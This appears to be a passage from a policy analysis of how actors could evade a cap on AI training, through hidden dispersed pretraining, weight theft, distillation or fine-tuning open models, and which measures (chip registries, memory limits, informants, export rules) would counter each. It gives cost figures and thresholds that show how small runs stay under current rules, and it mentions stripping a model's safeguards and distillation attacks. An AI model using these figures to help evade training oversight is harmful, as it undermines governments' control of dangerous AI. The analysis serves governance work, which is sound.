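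Better protection of weights pushes evaders towards hidden pretraining, so work against hidden pretraining becomes worthwhile once stealing weights costs more than pretraining in secret. If no existing model meets an evader's needs, the evader pays the full amount that the government adds to the cost of hidden pretraining. A state that wanted to surpass a frontier frozen by a cap on training would be in this position.

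Real costs are much less certain than these figures. The smallest hidden runs are cheap enough that some actors might rank the routes differently. Governments also face many evaders at once, and a measure that doesn't stop one may still stop another.

### Measures and the routes they affect

Some measures also bear on several routes, which makes the simple calculation too harsh on them. The entries in this table are rough judgements.

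| Measure | Hidden pretraining | Theft | Distillation | Open-weight fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security for closed weights | None | Strong | None | None |
| Account checks and information sharing by companies that sell models | None | None | Strong | None |
| Decisions not to publish weights | None | None | Some, since distillers often start from a published model | Strong, but only for future models |
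| Chip registry | Strong for large runs | Limits heavy use of the model | Limits reinforcement learning | Limits heavy post-training |
| Limits on small clusters | Strong | Some, for very large models | Little | Some, for very large models |
| Rewards for informants | Strong for large networks | Some | Little | Little |

The first three measures do nothing about hidden pretraining, but they address the routes that most evaders would try first. They differ in how long they stay useful. A developer can tighten account checks at any time, but a decision not to publish weights only helps before they are out. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and a successful theft is not much easier to undo.

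A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip. Rahman rates it as highly effective against private actors and moderately effective against states, with little burden on everyone else, provided that the chips' locations can also be verified. In one proposal for doing this, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

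Registries matter beyond pretraining because every route needs chips at some stage. Repeating DeepSeek's extra training for R1 in three months would take 96 H100s at full speed, but about 430 at the efficiency Marin's chips achieved. Rahman's cheapest hidden pretraining run needs only 32 chips, but for two years. A registry that could notice a few hundred missing chips would therefore be more likely to catch serious post-training than the smallest pretraining runs. It would also make it hard for a thief to serve a stolen model to many users, but it would do almost nothing to stop a small group from running one copy on a few machines.

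The draft treaty would leave clusters unmonitored based on computing speed alone, up to a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman points out that 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips stay under that limit while holding 4,000 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as 16 H100s. More memory lets a site train a larger model, which wastes less compute. He therefore proposes a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and estimates that it would raise the cost of a hidden run at 10^25 FLOP by about half. The memory limit would affect few ordinary users, since a standard eight-chip server holds 640 gigabytes.

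The memory limit would also make the largest copied models harder to run, which Rahman doesn't discuss. The 50 A100s could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a site within the proposed memory limit could not, even if it stored each weight in half a byte. An evader could still keep part of the model in slower ordinary memory and wait longer for answers, or use a smaller model such as DeepSeek-V3.

Unlike the other limits, informants depend on how many people know about the training. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. Such rewards would work immediately, even for chips already in use, and every extra site that the other limits forced an evader to use would add people who might talk. Rewards would be weak against tiny networks, which need hardly any staff. Rahman also rates them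 low against foreign state programmes, because their staff may have no safe way to claim a reward.

He also recommends surprise inspections, which the United States and Russia used on each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Inspectors would have to visit many suspected sites at once, because the newest training methods keep working when some sites drop out.

Rahman also rejects limiting internet speeds and monitoring internet traffic. Slower connections would make evasion much more expensive. The hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $31 million at 100 megabits a second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. But a government could only enforce such speeds by slowing everybody's connection far below what an average American home has now. Training traffic would be hard to identify through monitoring, because each site would need less than 40 megabits a second and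 nearly all internet traffic is encrypted. Measures aimed only at the connections between sites would also do nothing about the copying routes.

### Where the effort goes now

American policy in late 2026 is mostly about distillation, Chinese access to chips and the use of Chinese open models. The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September asks American AI companies to take three immediate steps:

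1. Look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that go straight to maximum usage.
2. Subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the data are worth less to them.
3. Share information with cloud platforms and resellers, because distillers spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection by any one of them.

None of these steps concerns hidden training. But the third is close to what Kryś and colleagues want for split training runs, which is for cloud companies to compare what they know about their customers. If providers learn to match customers for one purpose, they could use the same channels for the other.

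How well the steps will work is unclear. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that companies may be able to stop direct attempts fairly simply, but that distillers who buy conversations from third parties are much harder to block. Account checks can't catch a buyer who has no account. Companies have also added technical defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic now prevents users from editing a conversation's history, which had helped distillers extract the model's written reasoning. By mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation.

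The second strand is the rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips abroad because the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A January 2026 policy, published in the Federal Register, had begun to close this gap by requiring applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, says the new rule is meant to stop companies from evading the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

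This is the only current measure of the group that touches on dispersed compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The total can come from a single data centre or from several "linked" ones, meaning data centres that operate as one by sharing resources, balancing work and copying data. Rented sites used together for one training run could well fit that description.

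The threshold is too high to catch the runs that worry MIRI, however. The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 counts for about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals about

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Rahman's hidden run at 10^25 FLOP uses 544 chips of about that speed and would stay under it, while his run at 10^26 FLOP would exceed it about a hundredfold. At Marin's efficiency, 760 H100s could pass the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in roughly ten weeks. The rule also depends on what the chip seller knows about the chips' use, so a customer who rented smaller amounts from several unconnected companies might escape it. These limits don't make it a bad rule, because it is meant to slow Chinese companies that compete at the frontier, and they need many thousands of chips.

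The rule that tightens US export controls on chips also removes an export classification for AI model weights. The Biden administration created the classification in January 2025 to control where weights may go, as part of a wider scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce. Copying weights without permission is still a crime.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on open models on 20 November with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. After a seven-month investigation of companies including Airbnb and DoorDash, the chairmen warn that American businesses are coming to depend on Chinese models. They write that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products", which makes its descendants much harder to trace than a piece of equipment. They also say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest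 open model for a few thousand dollars of compute.

The report groups its 12 recommendations under five headings, which cover American alternatives, knowing which models companies use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction and working with allies. None of the headings mentions hidden training. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, an inventory of the AI components inside a product, and an American programme to build open-weight models.

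Most of these would affect lawful users but not evaders, because someone who intends to misuse a model does not bid for federal contracts. An American open-weight programme might even help evaders by giving them another strong model to download if the Chinese releases stopped. The proposal could well serve the chairmen's aim of commercial independence from China, but it would be a mistake to count the programme as a defence against unsupervised AI.

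The report does describe harm from the cheapest route, which requires no covert training. Several South Korean banks and other financial institutions suffered break-ins within a few days in late September and early October. According to public reports that the House Homeland Security Committee cites, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, could later matter for hidden training. It would pay informants who report violations of the chip export rules, and Rahman wants a parallel programme for people who report unauthorised training runs. In the meantime, the bill would help a little, since informants could be paid for reporting evaders who smuggled their chips.

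Together, these measures barely address dispersed pretraining, and the worked example suggests that this is broadly the right order of priorities while no cap exists. Evaders are also switching routes, as the example predicts. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the shortage of chips. Washington's pressure on chips made distillation more attractive, and the September advisory now puts pressure on distillation too.

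### Disagreements over priorities

The technology analyst Ben Thompson would give up on blocking distillation. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Willison, 2026) quotes his proposal for a law that would make collecting training data fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Thompson argues that stopping distillation is "nearly impossible", because it only involves asking a model questions, and that the law would let open American developers learn from closed ones.

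The first reason looks too strong. If the person who blamed part of Z.AI's delay on safeguards was right, companies can make distillation slower and more expensive without preventing it, and most enforcement does no more than that. The second reason is stronger, because the benefits to lawful developers are large and a small group with harmful plans can download a model anyway. Legal distillation would do harm mainly by helping a rival that wants to stay close to the frontier. Thompson's minimum version, limited to American companies, would let American labs keep refusing such a rival.

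Broad restrictions also hinder research. According to Nathan Lambert's accounts of how people use distillation, academic groups build open reasoning datasets from the answers of stronger models. A rule that treated every use of another model's answers as extraction would affect these groups before it affected Alibaba, because they have no lawyers to negotiate exceptions. The three steps in the September advisory are narrower because they target accounts that behave like industrial customers. Even so, an altered answer sent to the wrong user would spoil an honest experiment, and the user might never find out.

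Barnett's proposal to restrict research on distributed training has the same problem to a greater degree. Restricting the research now would immediately hurt the universities, companies and volunteer projects that want these methods for lawful reasons, and much of the knowledge is already public.

Heim and Pilz agree with the researchers at MIRI that governments should know who owns AI chips, but they disagree about which owners are too small to matter. Heim and Pilz would monitor the dozen or so companies able to supply a frontier run. The draft treaty would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100s, and Rahman would add the memory limit.

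Whether tracking large owners is enough depends on the kind of rule governments adopt. It is enough under a reporting rule, where extending the register to every small cluster would cost more and catch developers who had little reason to hide. Tracking only large owners fails under a cap at 10^24 FLOP, because two small sites could break it. Heim and Pilz were not writing about such a cap, so their argument is not a rebuttal of MIRI's.

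Their position could weaken without a cap if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which is easier to disperse than pretraining. Transformer notes that such developers may no longer need large buildings or long fibre links. Chip purchases would then be almost the only visible sign of training. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI when the article appeared, cautioned that nobody understood this way of training very well. Since then Moonshot has improved an open model substantially through more post-training, which makes the caveat more pressing.

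### Acting before the need

MIRI's researchers want governments to prepare before a cap exists, and the case for doing so depends on how long each measure takes. Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips to count operations would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. The chip industry would also have to stay concentrated long enough for the meters to spread, since a government can't require them from manufacturers it has no influence over.

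Location checks have the same difficulty. Rahman notes that manufacturers can't add them to existing chips unless the firmware already allows it, so a chip sold without them stays untracked until its owner scraps it. An evader could also combine tracked and untracked chips in the same run.

Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that one such system is 95 per cent accurate in data centres that cooperate, but accuracy falls when a customer splits the work between providers. Nobody has systematically tested the software against users who try to disguise their work. Existing tools are therefore weakest against dispersed training.

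Whether to prepare early also depends on how likely a cap is. Let K be the cost of preparing a measure, V the value it has even if no cap comes, D the value of having it ready if one does, and q the probability of a cap. Preparing is worthwhile if

q × D + V > K, or q > (K − V) ÷ D.

Suppose a hypothetical chip registry costs $300 million to set up and would be worth $5 billion under a cap. With no other use, it would be worth building if the probability of a cap were above 6 per cent. If it also brought $200 million of benefits by exposing smugglers and unauthorised post-training, that threshold would fall to 2 per cent. The second case is more realistic, because chip tracking is relevant to every route.

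The same calculation makes a weaker case for adopting the memory limit now. D should count only what a government would lose by waiting, and a legislature can include a memory limit when it writes the treaty. Until then, there is no registration rule for the limit to amend, because neither Europe nor California registers clusters. A limit set years in advance would probably also be wrong by the time anybody needed it. Ansari observes that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months while the European threshold has not changed. Memory per chip is growing too, so the total memory of 16 H100s today may fit on a handful of chips in 2032. Inspections and rewards for reporting illegal training can also wait for the law they would enforce.

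Early spending on a registry could also draw people away from weight security, because some of the officials and engineers who could design one could also help companies protect their weights. The companies admit that they can't keep out the best-equipped states, and a theft just before a halt would give an evader a much better model than a hidden run could. Any government that expects a cap would therefore do well to pay for weight security first, and then for the parts of chip tracking that take longest.

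Governments that put off the rest of this work should get some warning, because dispersed pretraining becomes more attractive if strong open models stop being released, and Beijing has a large influence over whether that happens. In July, Xi Jinping promised at a conference in Shanghai to promote Chinese open-source models abroad, even though regulators were reportedly considering limits on foreign access (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). Alibaba then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, having kept those of its predecessor private in May. Willison relays Thompson's guess that the speech contributed to the decision.

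The start of serious negotiations over a cap would be another sign. If the releases did stop, the models already in circulation would keep working and, at the present pace, would take a year or more to fall far behind. That is probably enough time to write a memory limit or set up a register of chip owners, but much too little to put meters into the world's chips.
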